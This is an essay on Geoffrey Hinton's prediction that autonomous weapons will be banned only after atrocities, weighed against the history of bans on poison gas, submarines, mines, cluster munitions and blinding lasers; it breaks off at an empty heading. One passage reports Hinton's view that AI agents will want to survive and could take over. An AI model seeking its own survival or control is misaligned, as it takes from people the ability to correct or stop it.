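# Geoffrey Hinton's claim that autonomous weapons will be banned only after atrocities

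## What Hinton said and what the claim means

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He spent his career on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Nearly all of today's AI builds on that work, for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. He left Google in spring 2023 and has since given many interviews about the dangers of AI. Most of his warnings are about machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking control, but some are about weapons. He has predicted that countries will agree on rules for weapons that choose and kill people by themselves only after "very nasty things" have happened, as with chemical weapons.

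A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks human targets without further human action. A drone qualifies if a soldier sends it toward a stretch of front and it then picks out a person and dives, but not if a soldier steers it by video link, however much software it carries. Fortune (2022) used much the same definition, but states dispute the details, which determine what a treaty would cover. One witness told a UK Parliament committee that the British definition includes only machines "capable of accepting higher-level intent", and that Britain classes most of what other countries call autonomous weapons as "automated". A government using such a narrow definition could renounce autonomous weapons and still build most of the weapons that other countries call autonomous.

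Several agreements are linked to Geneva by name or history, and Hinton does not distinguish between them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans using chemical and biological weapons in war, but not owning them. The Geneva Conventions are four treaties of 1949 that protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians; they do not ban particular weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty of 1980 to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Diplomats meet in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans making, holding and using chemical weapons and provides for inspections.

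So Hinton is using the name loosely when he says that AI weapons may one day get "things like the Geneva Convention". He most likely has the 1925 Protocol in mind, since he ties the name to the gas attacks of the First World War. This matters for his prediction because the Protocol came seven years after the war and banned only the use of chemical weapons, while the treaty that banned the weapons themselves came 75 years after the war.

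### From campaigner to pessimist

When Hinton first took up the subject, he supported a pre-emptive ban, one that states agree before a weapon is widely used in war. A reactive ban comes after the weapon has done harm on a large scale. *2024 Nobel laureate in Physics raises concerns about killer robots*, published by the coalition Stop Killer Robots, lists three open letters that he backed. In October 2013 he endorsed one in which more than 270 engineers, computer scientists and AI experts asked for a ban on weapons that decide to use violent force without human control. In July 2015 he signed another, which had nearly 35,000 signatories. They warned against an arms race in military AI and wanted states to head it off by banning weapons beyond "meaningful human control". He helped to write the third, dated 2 November 2017. According to Mines Action Canada, he, the law professor Ian Kerr and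 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, to take a leading position on efforts to ban autonomous weapons. They argued that the weapons crossed a "clear moral line".

In May 2023, Hinton suggested that a global agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention might be a good first step toward rules on weaponised AI, as Hamilton (2023) reported in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than humans*. He did not yet say that a catastrophe would have to come first. He sounded less confident that summer at a conference in Toronto, where he said it might be hard to stop the military-industrial complex from producing combat robots (Mezha.Media, *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton isn't convinced that good technology will triumph over bad technology*, 2023). In October, on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, he was still asking governments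 to commit to not building them (Hogg, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people' to stop it from being switched off*, 2023).

The prediction itself seems to date from early 2024. An October 2024 opinion article in the Kyiv Post credits it to a December 2023 interview with the Japanese daily Yomiuri Shimbun, probably by mistake. Two accounts of that interview exist in English, The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Abeoji' Jeffrey Hinton "Concerns Over Generative AI Dominating Human Society"* and a blog's translation, *Fear of AI social domination* (2023). Both report Hinton's fear that wars could become uncontrollable once AI picks the targets, and the blog adds his remark that AI weapons would make it easier for rich countries to invade poor ones. Neither mentions chemical weapons or the Kyiv Post article's other example, an AI that sets out to deal with climate change and concludes that humanity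 is the problem.

That climate example comes from an interview with a different Japanese paper, Nihon Keizai Shimbun (Nikkei), which The Asia Business Daily summarised in March 2024. A short digest posted on PeerJ, *"The Godfather of AI" Hinton*, links to Nikkei's Chinese edition of 22 March and gives the climate example and the chemical-weapons parallel together, in phrases very close to the Kyiv Post's. The Kyiv Post also quotes Hinton on competition between tech companies and between nations, which matches the Yomiuri interview, so its writer seems to have combined the two interviews. Nikkei is the likelier source for the chemical-weapons remark, but the evidence is second-hand, and The Asia Business Daily's summary omits the parallel.

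The version Hinton gave the Irish broadcaster RTÉ in April 2024 is better sourced, because RTÉ's *Godfather of AI warns of 'battle robots' of the future* quotes him directly. He said battle robots were "inevitably coming". Something like the Geneva Convention might follow "eventually", he said, but "we'll have to have very nasty things happen first, just like with chemical weapons".

He was blunter in December 2024, at a press conference in Stockholm before the Nobel ceremony. "There isn't going to be any regulation there," he said of lethal autonomous weapons, in CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). Taken literally, this rules out even a ban after atrocities. He had just called the weapons a short-term danger, so he may only have meant the next few years.

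Hinton gave his fullest account of the argument in July 2025, on the One Decision podcast episode *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He said nobody would stop the development of autonomous weapons. His "one hope" was that after armies had used them, governments would react as they did after the First World War, each telling the others "I'm willing not to do it if you won't do it". He thought the rules on chemical weapons had "actually worked", and as proof he said that nobody was using such weapons in Ukraine. His analogy holds only if that factual claim, or something close to it, is true.

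### Why he expects no early ban

Hinton's pessimism is partly about governments as lawmakers. In Stockholm he pointed out that European AI regulations contain a clause exempting military uses, and concluded that "Governments are unwilling to regulate themselves". That overstates the case, since every arms treaty, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, binds the armed forces of the governments that join it. The European exemption does show that states will not settle the question of weapons in a law about something else.

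Hinton told a more revealing story on One Decision, though he was recalling events from about ten years earlier. Around 2015, he and others wrote to Britain's defence minister to say that autonomous weapons were coming and needed regulation. As he recalled it, the civil service replied first that the weapons were far in the future and acting now would be premature, and then that they could be very useful, so Britain might not want to regulate them. An official who held both views would oppose a treaty as premature before the weapons existed, and would still oppose it afterwards because they were useful.

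Hinton's main reason is competition. In Stockholm he described an arms race among the major suppliers, naming the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Israel and possibly Sweden. On the podcast he added a technical reason why none of them will hold back. He expects swarms of drones that coordinate among themselves with little or no radio contact, and when swarms fight each other, "you don't have time for people to be involved in kill decisions". An army that insisted on human approval for each shot would expect to lose to one that did not. But competition can also be a reason to want a treaty. The witness before the UK Parliament committee complained that Britain, by opposing any new agreement, was leaving its enemies free to develop autonomous weapons and use them against it. Rivals who fear each other's weapons sometimes do agree to limits, so Hinton must think they will not do so in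 this case until they have seen the weapons used.

He returns most often to soldiers' deaths. He argued on the podcast that powerful countries hold back from invading weak ones mainly because "the bodies of teenagers come back in bags" and voters are angry. Sending robots instead removes that restraint. According to dev.ua, he made the same point in late 2025 with the example of Grenada, the small Caribbean island that the United States invaded in 1983. If he is right, rich countries have a special reason to want these weapons, and their voters have less reason to object.

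Hinton does think states can cooperate on some AI risks. In the same podcast he said that China, the United States and all the smaller players could work together to prevent an AI takeover, much as Washington and Moscow worked to prevent nuclear war at the height of the Cold War. Two days later, in a speech in Shanghai, he explained that he takes the danger seriously because AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people assign to them (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC in Shanghai*). Every government would lose from a takeover, so each has a selfish reason to help the others avoid it, whereas an autonomous weapon benefits its owner and harms someone else.

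He may not always have drawn the line there. According to The Asia Business Daily's account of the Nikkei interview, Hinton said that "No one wants a future ruled by AI" and that this would form the basis for countries to coordinate rules on AI weapons. The sentence was translated from Japanese to Korean and then to English, with machine help, so its exact wording is unreliable. If it is roughly right, then in March 2024 he still thought a shared fear of AI could lead to weapons rules without an atrocity happening first.

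### Ukraine and the change of view in 2026

In June 2026 Hinton told NBC News that Russia's war in Ukraine had changed his thinking about military AI. *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI's role in warfare after Ukraine conflict* (Çıtak, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think it's more complicated than I used to think" and "Ukraine is surviving because of drones." He found it hard to argue that one country should refrain from using a technology that modern warfare depends on, and he called the situation "a mess". The Romanian journalist Jucan (2026) described this as a change of mind in the headline of *Unul din „nașii AI”*. Hinton's quoted words are milder, and in them he did not take back his support for a ban or his prediction about when one would come.

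Still, the remark complicates his earlier statements, in which the weapons belong to rich countries that want to invade poor ones. In Ukraine a smaller and poorer country is using drones to hold off a larger one, and a ban that bound the defender might itself do harm. How much harm would depend on how the ban defined autonomous weapons. Human pilots operate most of Ukraine's drones, as Çıtak also notes, so a ban on weapons that choose their own human targets would not affect most of its present defence. That may be changing. On 6 July, four weeks after the interview appeared, a Russian drone steered by AI killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

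### Three claims in one sentence

Hinton's statement to RTÉ combines three claims: that no ban will come before atrocities, that atrocities will then lead to one, and that chemical weapons are the right model for both predictions. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

A treaty or protocol that legally binds the states that join it would refute the claim that no ban comes before atrocities, if states adopted it while the harm was still small. A political declaration would not be enough. Hinton never says how much harm makes an atrocity, but his comparison is with the gas warfare of 1914–18, so it is fairer to read him as meaning harm on a large scale. If any death counted, the condition would already have been met in Zaporizhzhia, and no later event could prove him wrong. Pre-emptive bans on other weapons would also count against him, though less directly, since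 they would show that states do not always wait for atrocities.

A ban is harder to define. Suppose a hundred states sign a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons before any atrocity, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel stay out. Hinton's prediction would be wrong as worded, but his reasoning could still be right, because it is all about the countries that make the weapons, and those countries would still be making them. Such a treaty should probably count against the wording immediately, and against the reasoning only if the countries outside it later changed what they build or how they fight. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would avoid this problem, because any major power that belongs to the convention could block it.

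Hinton's claim that atrocities will bring a ban is much weaker than most retellings suggest. Both to RTÉ and on the podcast, he said only that they "may", and he called this a hope. Richard Dearlove, the former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service who co-hosted the podcast, went further and said that arms control after catastrophes had been "historically reasonably successful". The claim that atrocities may lead to a ban is almost impossible to refute, but the stronger claim that large-scale harm makes a ban likely can be tested. Evidence against it would include weapons that killed great numbers of people but were never prohibited, and treaties that came many decades after the harm, since by then other causes could explain them. If Hinton is right that no ban will come before atrocities, but none follows them either, then weapons of this kind will never be banned, which is what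 he seemed to be saying in Stockholm.

The analogy with chemical weapons fails if states gave them up for reasons that don't apply to autonomous weapons. If generals were willing to give up gas because it won them few battles, states are unlikely to give up a weapon that a country needs to survive, as Hinton now says Ukraine needs drones. The analogy is also weaker if the treaties did not hold, and Hamilton pointed out in May 2023 that the Chemical Weapons Convention had not prevented likely Syrian attacks with chlorine and sarin.

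Two of Hinton's own arguments also cast doubt on the claim. He hopes for a bargain in which each side gives up the weapon if the other does. That suits enemies who have both suffered from the weapon, as the armies of the First World War had. It suits much less well the war he fears most, in which a rich country sends robots into a poor one and only the poor one suffers. And when Dearlove suggested a disarmament treaty for AI in general, Hinton said it could not work because AI has too many good uses for anyone to stop its development and no country would give inspectors access to all its servers. He had already told The Asia Business Daily in December 2023 that AI was much harder to regulate than nuclear weapons. Both remarks were about AI as a whole, and a ban on weapons alone would require less. But a drone's autonomy depends largely on its software, which an inspector would find much harder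 to count than gas shells.

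## The chemical weapons precedent

States banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had developed one. Germany, France and Britain had all joined that ban when they began to gas each other's soldiers in the First World War, where Hinton's parallel starts. Gas was banned again in response to those attacks, so its history is a test of both parts of his prediction, that autonomous weapons won't be banned before they cause atrocities and that they will be banned afterwards.

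### The ban that came first

Russia called the first Hague Peace Conference because it feared an arms race it could not afford. The conference failed to limit armaments, but its *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* of 29 July 1899 committed the states that joined it not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The declaration applied only in wars between those states, and it stopped applying once any other state joined the fighting. The conference also adopted rules for war on land that forbade poison and poisoned arms, and a second Hague conference repeated them in 1907. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) reports that the poison rule passed without any real discussion and that the American delegation rejected the gas declaration at both conferences.

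On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops released 150 tonnes of chlorine from their front-line trenches and let it drift toward the French (Jones, *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*). In an essay in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (edited by Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017), the historian Ulf Schmidt argues that the German army chose to release the gas from steel cylinders partly because they were not projectiles. Four days after the attack, Britain's prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told the king that it was "not perhaps an infraction of the literal terms" of the Hague agreement.

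The rule against poison had no such gap, at least on a plain reading. But Miloš Vec, a legal historian writing in the same collection, found that pre-war legal commentaries nearly always took it to be about things like poisoned wells and food. After the war, German lawyers argued that gas was not poison, that the 1907 convention had not applied to this war, and that France had used gas first. (France had used a non-lethal irritant in August 1914.) Vec finds the German defence inconsistent. It is probably fairest to say that Germany kept to the letter of the gas declaration, broke the rule on poison, and defeated the purpose of both.

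Tighter drafting would have covered the cylinders, but it probably would not have kept gas out of the war. At Loos, in September 1915, the British fired gas from mortars, which Schmidt considers the first breach of the declaration's literal terms. By the armistice the armies had fired an estimated 66 million gas shells. Vec found hardly any official protest from governments over Ypres, and the one formal appeal he describes came from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in February 1918. By then the declaration no longer bound anyone, because the United States, which had never joined it, had entered the war in 1917.

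Some pre-war rules held up better. The ICRC blog article *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury* gives the example of an 1868 ban on incendiary bullets. German pilots received written orders to fire such bullets only at observation balloons, and British and French pilots asked for similar orders because they feared execution if the enemy caught them with the ammunition. The ban was weakened but not abandoned, perhaps because following most of it put the pilots at little disadvantage.

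Estimates of the harm from gas vary. Nicholls, in *Chemical weapons table*, gives 1.24 million casualties for the whole war, including about 88,500 deaths, and History News Network gives perhaps a million casualties and about 90,000 deaths. Jones puts the number of victims at only half a million. The medical records are incomplete and Russian losses are disputed, so the agreement on deaths may only mean that later writers rely on the same early estimates. Estimates for Ypres vary even more. Trefz, in *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare Part I*, cites an American post-war study that counted 350 deaths from the first six attacks combined, and other accounts that put the dead at 5,000. If the low figure is right, the attack that made gas notorious killed fewer people than many ordinary days on the Western Front. Outrage at a new weapon does not depend only on how many people it kills,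 so Hinton's "very nasty things" might not need to be very large to prompt a ban.

### Ten years to the Geneva Protocol

The war did lead to a ban, but indirectly. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 forbade Germany to make or import poison gas and left the victors free to do so. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces what came next through the records of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. When Britain raised the question of gas in 1920, the League's military advisers replied that gas was cruel, but no more so than some other common methods if armies used it only against combatants. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921–22, experts from the great powers similarly concluded that states could ban gas attacks on cities but not on troops. The American delegation rejected that advice and got a ban on all use of gas in war included in a treaty. The treaty never took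 effect because France objected to its rules on submarines and refused to ratify it.

The Protocol was a by-product of a conference on the arms trade. In May 1925 the American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. States without a chemical industry saw that this would leave them helpless against neighbours who could make their own, and the delegates concluded that a ban on trade would achieve little without a ban on use. They therefore adopted the Washington wording, added bacteriological warfare at Poland's insistence, and signed the Protocol on 17 June 1925. The ban on gas was a reaction to its use in the war, but the ban on bacteriological weapons was pre-emptive, since the League's experts had found no wartime use of them.

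Some of this history fits Hinton's account badly. Memories of the trenches were only part of the motive. Lord Robert Cecil, the British politician who kept the subject alive at the League, argued largely from the danger of future attacks, above all aircraft dropping gas on cities. The delegates also had an earlier ban to build on. The American who drafted the Washington text had cited the Hague agreements, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* describes the Protocol as a direct descendant of the 1899 declaration. Although that ban had failed, it let the diplomats of the 1920s claim to be restoring a principle. It is impossible to know whether they would have agreed on a new one with only the horror of the war to motivate them.

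The Protocol was weak even as a ban on use. It provides for no inspections, and the *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* binds the parties only "as between themselves", so a member could still gas an enemy that had not joined. Many governments weakened it further when they ratified. According to the list of parties in ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925*, Britain and the Soviet Union reserved the right to ignore it toward any enemy whose forces or allies broke it. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* explains that these reservations made the treaty in effect a promise not to use gas first. The United States, whose proposal had started the process, ratified on 10 April 1975, almost fifty years after signing.

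### From a partial ban to a full one

Fascist Italy had ratified the Protocol, but it used gas in its conquest of Ethiopia about ten years after signing. Japan used gas in China from 1937. This was not strictly a breach, because Japan had not ratified the Protocol. The Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* notes that Japan and the United States were the only great powers that had not. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas.

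The worst breach came in the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988. The UN confirmed in 1984 that Iraq was using chemical weapons, and Iraq kept using them for four more years. Nicholls suggests about 100,000 Iranian casualties and 20,000 deaths, but puts a question mark after both figures. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq, with gas that killed about 5,000 people. It is doubtful whether the Protocol covered a government's attack on its own citizens, since it was a contract between states about war.

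Talks on a full ban had made little progress until then. The United States put forward a draft treaty in 1984, and the EU Consortium credits Iraq's attacks with speeding up the negotiations later in the decade. The negotiations led to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which binds its members under all circumstances, so they may not even retaliate with gas. A permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), carries out inspections. By April 2024 the convention had 193 members. In July 2023 the OPCW certified that they had destroyed all their declared stocks, 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent.

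Part of this history weakens Hinton's argument against a treaty on AI, which was that AI has too many good uses. Delegates in the 1920s said much the same about the chemicals in poison gas, many of which industry needed. The eventual solution, which Zanders traces to the League's technical committees, was to define a chemical weapon by the purpose for which someone holds the chemical. The 1993 convention uses that definition, so factories can still make chlorine for ordinary purposes. The same approach might work in principle for targeting software, though inspecting the code would still be hard.

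The convention has not ended chemical warfare. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed between 400 and 1,400 people, by Nicholls's figures. Syria had belonged to the Geneva Protocol since 1968 but had not joined the convention. It joined within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017. Hinton's evidence that the rules work, the absence of chemical weapons in Ukraine, is also doubtful. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, but Russia denied it.

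The intervals, to the nearest month, are these:

| From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Hague gas declaration, 29 July 1899 | Ypres, 22 April 1915 | 15 years 9 months |
| Ypres | Geneva Protocol signed, 17 June 1925 | 10 years 2 months |
| Ypres | Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, 13 January 1993 | 77 years 9 months |
| Ypres | Convention in force, with inspections, 29 April 1997 | 82 years |
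| Halabja, 16 March 1988 | Convention opened for signature | 4 years 10 months |

The full ban on chemical weapons came so long after Ypres that it is hard to give the First World War much credit for it. Iraq's attacks support Hinton's claim far better, because the treaty followed within about ten years. But the Cold War was ending in those same years, and the two countries with the largest stocks of gas were becoming more open to inspections. Halabja probably hastened a treaty that the superpowers had by then become willing to sign.

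### Why armies held back in the Second World War

The best evidence that restraint on gas can work comes from Europe between 1939 and 1945. The main powers had huge stockpiles of gas but did not use it against each other in battle, even in a war with few other limits. The restraint applied only to fighting, since the SS murdered people with gas in the camps. Scholars disagree about why the powers held back, and the value of the precedent for a weapon that armies find useful depends on the answer.

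Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation. Each side had gas, and the reservations to the Protocol amounted to a public threat to use it in reply. Italy and Japan gassed enemies who could not retaliate in kind. Fear does less to explain American restraint toward Japan near the end of the war. By then Japan had little means of retaliating, and President Roosevelt, a firm opponent of gas, was dead. Price also notes that racist propaganda had made gas more acceptable to much of the American public.

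If fear of retaliation was nonetheless the main cause of restraint, equally strong countries might not use autonomous weapons against each other. But a poor country facing a rich one would have no such protection, and that is the war Hinton fears most. Deterrence would also be harder because violations would be harder to detect. Doctors can recognise gas injuries, but a strike by a drone that chose its own target may look exactly like one by a drone with a pilot.

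The military drawbacks of gas only partly explain why it was restricted. Gas depended on the wind, and at Loos the British gassed hundreds of their own men. Masks soon limited the deaths. Price quotes M. W. Royse, who wrote in 1928 that the more efficient a weapon is, the less likely the rules of war are to restrict it. If that were the whole explanation, the history of gas would offer no hope of a ban on drones that win battles. But armies evidently thought gas was useful. By the end of the war, gas shells made up about half of what the German artillery fired, and all the main armies planned to use more gas in 1919. Gas did not win the war, but it wore soldiers out and put large numbers of them in hospital.

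According to Price's summary, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) that organisational culture, meaning an army's settled ideas about how to fight, explains why the armies of the 1940s were unprepared for gas warfare and did not start it. He also gives the legal ban some role. This kind of restraint lasts only while a weapon is marginal to an army's plans. Ukraine and Russia have already built much of their fighting around drones, and letting those drones choose their own targets would be a smaller step than using gas would have been for an army that had never trained with it.

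Price himself attributes the restraint to a moral taboo against gas as a weapon civilised states do not use. He thinks the taboo was not inevitable and owed much to luck. The circumstances that might have led to gas warfare in Europe never arose, and afterwards people treated this history of non-use as a reason not to use gas. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, one argument was that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it, though nobody present knew why he had not. Price also cites evidence that Germany gave chemical weapons low priority partly because of legal restraints. If so, the treaties of 1899 and 1925 may have contributed to the unpreparedness that Legro describes, and the two explanations conflict less than they seem to.

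Of the four, the taboo offers the most hope of limiting the use of a weapon that works, because it could restrain an army that expected to gain from using it. But the taboo took decades to form, and much of its strength came from a major war in which chemical weapons stayed in storage. Autonomous weapons may never have such a period of disuse, since the first civilian deaths from an AI-steered drone have already been reported in Zaporizhzhia.

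On gas alone, Hinton is wrong about the order of events and partly right about the outcome. States agreed to a pre-emptive ban, but it failed in the first major war between its members. Gas attacks in that war led to a second ban within about ten years, but it covered only use, and many members kept the right to retaliate with gas. The full ban came 67 years later, after gas had killed thousands more people.

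## When other weapons were banned

Gas is only one case, so the table compares it with nine other weapons to see whether bans usually follow atrocities. It draws mainly on the case histories in Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of why some limits on weapons work. The dates of first large-scale use involve some judgement. For example, Swedish mortars scattered small grenades in 1840, but armies first used cluster munitions widely in the Second World War.

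| Weapon | First large-scale use | Ban | Which came first | Did the main users or makers join? | Did the ban hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets | None before the ban | 1868 | Ban | Yes | In spirit |
| Poison gas | 1915 | 1899, 1925, 1993 | Ban, then use, then two more bans | Most | Not in 1915; mostly since 1925 |
| Bombing of cities | First World War | 1907 (undefended towns only) | Ban | Yes | No |
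| Unrestricted submarine warfare | 1915 | 1930, 1936 | Use | Yes | No |
| Biological weapons | About 1940, by Japan in China | 1925 (use), 1972 (possession) | Ban on use, then use, then ban on possession | Not Japan in 1925; yes after 1972 | Mostly, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 2017 | Use | No | No |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | None | 1967 | Ban | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | None | 1995 | Ban | Yes | Yes |
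| Anti-personnel mines | Second World War | 1997 | Use | Not the US, Russia or China | Mostly, among members |
| Cluster munitions | Second World War | 2008 | Use | Not the US, Russia, China or Israel | Yes, among members |

In six of the ten cases the ban came before atrocities, so states do not always wait for them. But armies used three of those six weapons (gas, bombs on cities and germs) within sixteen years of the ban. The other three bans, on exploding bullets, nuclear weapons in orbit and blinding lasers, have lasted. No major army had built its plans around any of these weapons.

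The exploding bullet is the clearest example of a pre-emptive ban. Russia developed one in 1863 to blow up ammunition stores, and by 1867 had a version that would also explode on hitting a person. It then called a conference, and in 1868 the European powers renounced explosive projectiles under 400 grams. Armies now violate the declaration's wording by firing small explosive rounds at equipment, but they rarely use bullets meant to explode inside the body. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is a less clear example because, although it banned nuclear weapons from space before anyone had put them there, its negotiators knew from Hiroshima what the weapons did.

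### Harm without a lasting ban

Submarines are the strongest counterexample to the hope that atrocities lead to working rules. Under the law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and see to the safety of the crew. A submarine that surfaced to do this could be rammed or shot at, and it had no room for survivors. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* without warning and killed more than 1,000 people. After the war Britain proposed abolishing submarines, but France and others refused, and treaties of 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rules. Hitler ordered his submarine crews to obey them in September 1939, then began relaxing the order within weeks. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The main users of submarines had agreed to the rules by treaty, but a submarine could not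 follow them and remain much use.

The bombing of cities followed the same pattern, although the law came earlier. The 1907 Hague conference forbade attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", and German air raids then killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. When the Second World War began, Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended. Germany and Britain showed more restraint toward each other until 24 August 1940, when German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides soon abandoned restraint. Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians during the war, but states have never banned bombers, though a 1980 CCW protocol forbids dropping incendiary bombs on populated areas.

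War can even make a weapon more respectable. The historian Éric Germain argues in *Out of sight, out of reach* (2016) that the slaughter in the trenches partly rehabilitated long-distance weapons that people had thought cowardly. Something similar could happen with autonomous weapons if people who have watched soldiers die in Ukraine come to think it more humane to send machines in their place.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of great harm without an effective ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 helped limit the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, when many people had expected 25 to 30, but it let five of them keep their weapons for the time being. A treaty banning the weapons altogether came in 2017, 72 years after Hiroshima, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

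### Mines and cluster munitions

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which go on killing after a war, fit Hinton's prediction best. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, and they had killed thousands of civilians. Many armies ignored the CCW's existing rules about marking minefields. A group of non-governmental organisations began campaigning for a full ban in 1992, but only 14 states supported one at the CCW's 1995 conference, and the amended rules of 1996 still allowed the mines. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, and 122 of them signed a treaty in 1997. Campaigners against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, also left the CCW after one failed conference, as World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out. Norway led the talks that followed, and 94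 states signed the resulting treaty in 2008.

The amount of harm explains little about when the cluster ban came. Sean Watts, an American law professor, gives the figures in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons* (2015). The United States dropped between 285 million and 400 million cluster bomblets during the Vietnam War, and Sweden and other states proposed a ban in 1974 without success. Israel's use of up to 4.6 million in Lebanon in 2006, less than a sixtieth of the Vietnam War number, seems to have shifted opinion toward a ban. Duds there killed perhaps 265 civilians over the next three years. By 2006 there was also a mine treaty to copy and a government willing to negotiate a ban without consensus, and these probably mattered more than the number of victims.

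Both treaties changed their members' behaviour. By 2022 members of the mine treaty had destroyed more than 53 million mines, and Scharre and Lamberth found no case of a member of the cluster convention using the weapon. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, used both weapons in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty, and Lithuania also left the cluster convention. Scharre and Lamberth had already suggested that many countries joined after the Cold War because they thought they no longer needed the weapons. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, accordingly describes the present as "challenging times".

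### The blinding-laser protocol

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons before a catastrophe cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers more than any other precedent. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, recounts the protocol's history. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. By 1995 several countries had laser weapons programmes, and China and the United States were working on lasers designed to damage eyesight. The weapons were close to full production, and the Red Cross warned that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle.

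Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986. The ICRC had not appealed against gas until 1918, but this time it acted before there were any victims. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of military, legal and medical experts. Some argued that blinding was an unacceptable way to fight, and others argued that such cheap weapons would soon reach terrorists and repressive governments. According to an estimate in the report of the 1991 meeting, rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes this helped persuade armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. The ICRC also showed the public photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, so the campaign for a pre-emptive ban still drew on the memory of an earlier atrocity.

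The United States had been developing laser weapons for more than twenty years and had resisted any limits. In September 1995, shortly before the CCW conference opened in Vienna, the Pentagon announced a new policy against lasers designed to blind permanently. The American delegation then said it would join the emerging consensus if the protocol did not restrict lasers for targeting, range-finding and disabling optical equipment. France and Germany wanted to forbid blinding as a method of war, but Britain and the United States wanted to forbid only weapons designed for it. The conference adopted the American version on 13 October 1995.

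The resulting protocol is narrow. It bars states from using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, but not from making or keeping them. States may also use lasers to dazzle people temporarily, to kill them, or to attack a tank's sensors, even if this accidentally blinds someone. Charles Dunlap, a retired American general, objected on Just Security that the ban assumes blindness is incurable, an assumption medicine may overturn. Still, the ban has worked, and twenty years later neither its admirers nor its critics could point to any use of the weapon in war.

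The law professor Rebecca Crootof replied to Human Rights Watch within weeks. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof 2015) combined her own historical study with Watts's into a list of twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Blinding lasers met many of them. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and a dazzling laser could often do the same job. Of the twelve conditions, she found that only the campaign's energy clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Some of these weapons were already in use, they could do things no human soldier could, and nobody agreed on which ones a ban should cover. She thought they had more in common with submarines and crossbows than with blinding lasers. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, at least for use against Christians, but it was in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century.

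Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this. In its memorandum, it grants that autonomous weapons, unlike blinding lasers, could revolutionise war, and argues that this makes an early ban more urgent. That is a good reason to want a ban, but Crootof's question was whether states would agree to one and keep it. The campaign answers that question better with its argument that rich countries' lead would be short. A weapon is worth less to an army if its enemies will soon have it too, so even a powerful weapon may be worth giving up. But when armies accepted this argument before, they were giving up a weapon they could easily do without.

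### Why some bans work

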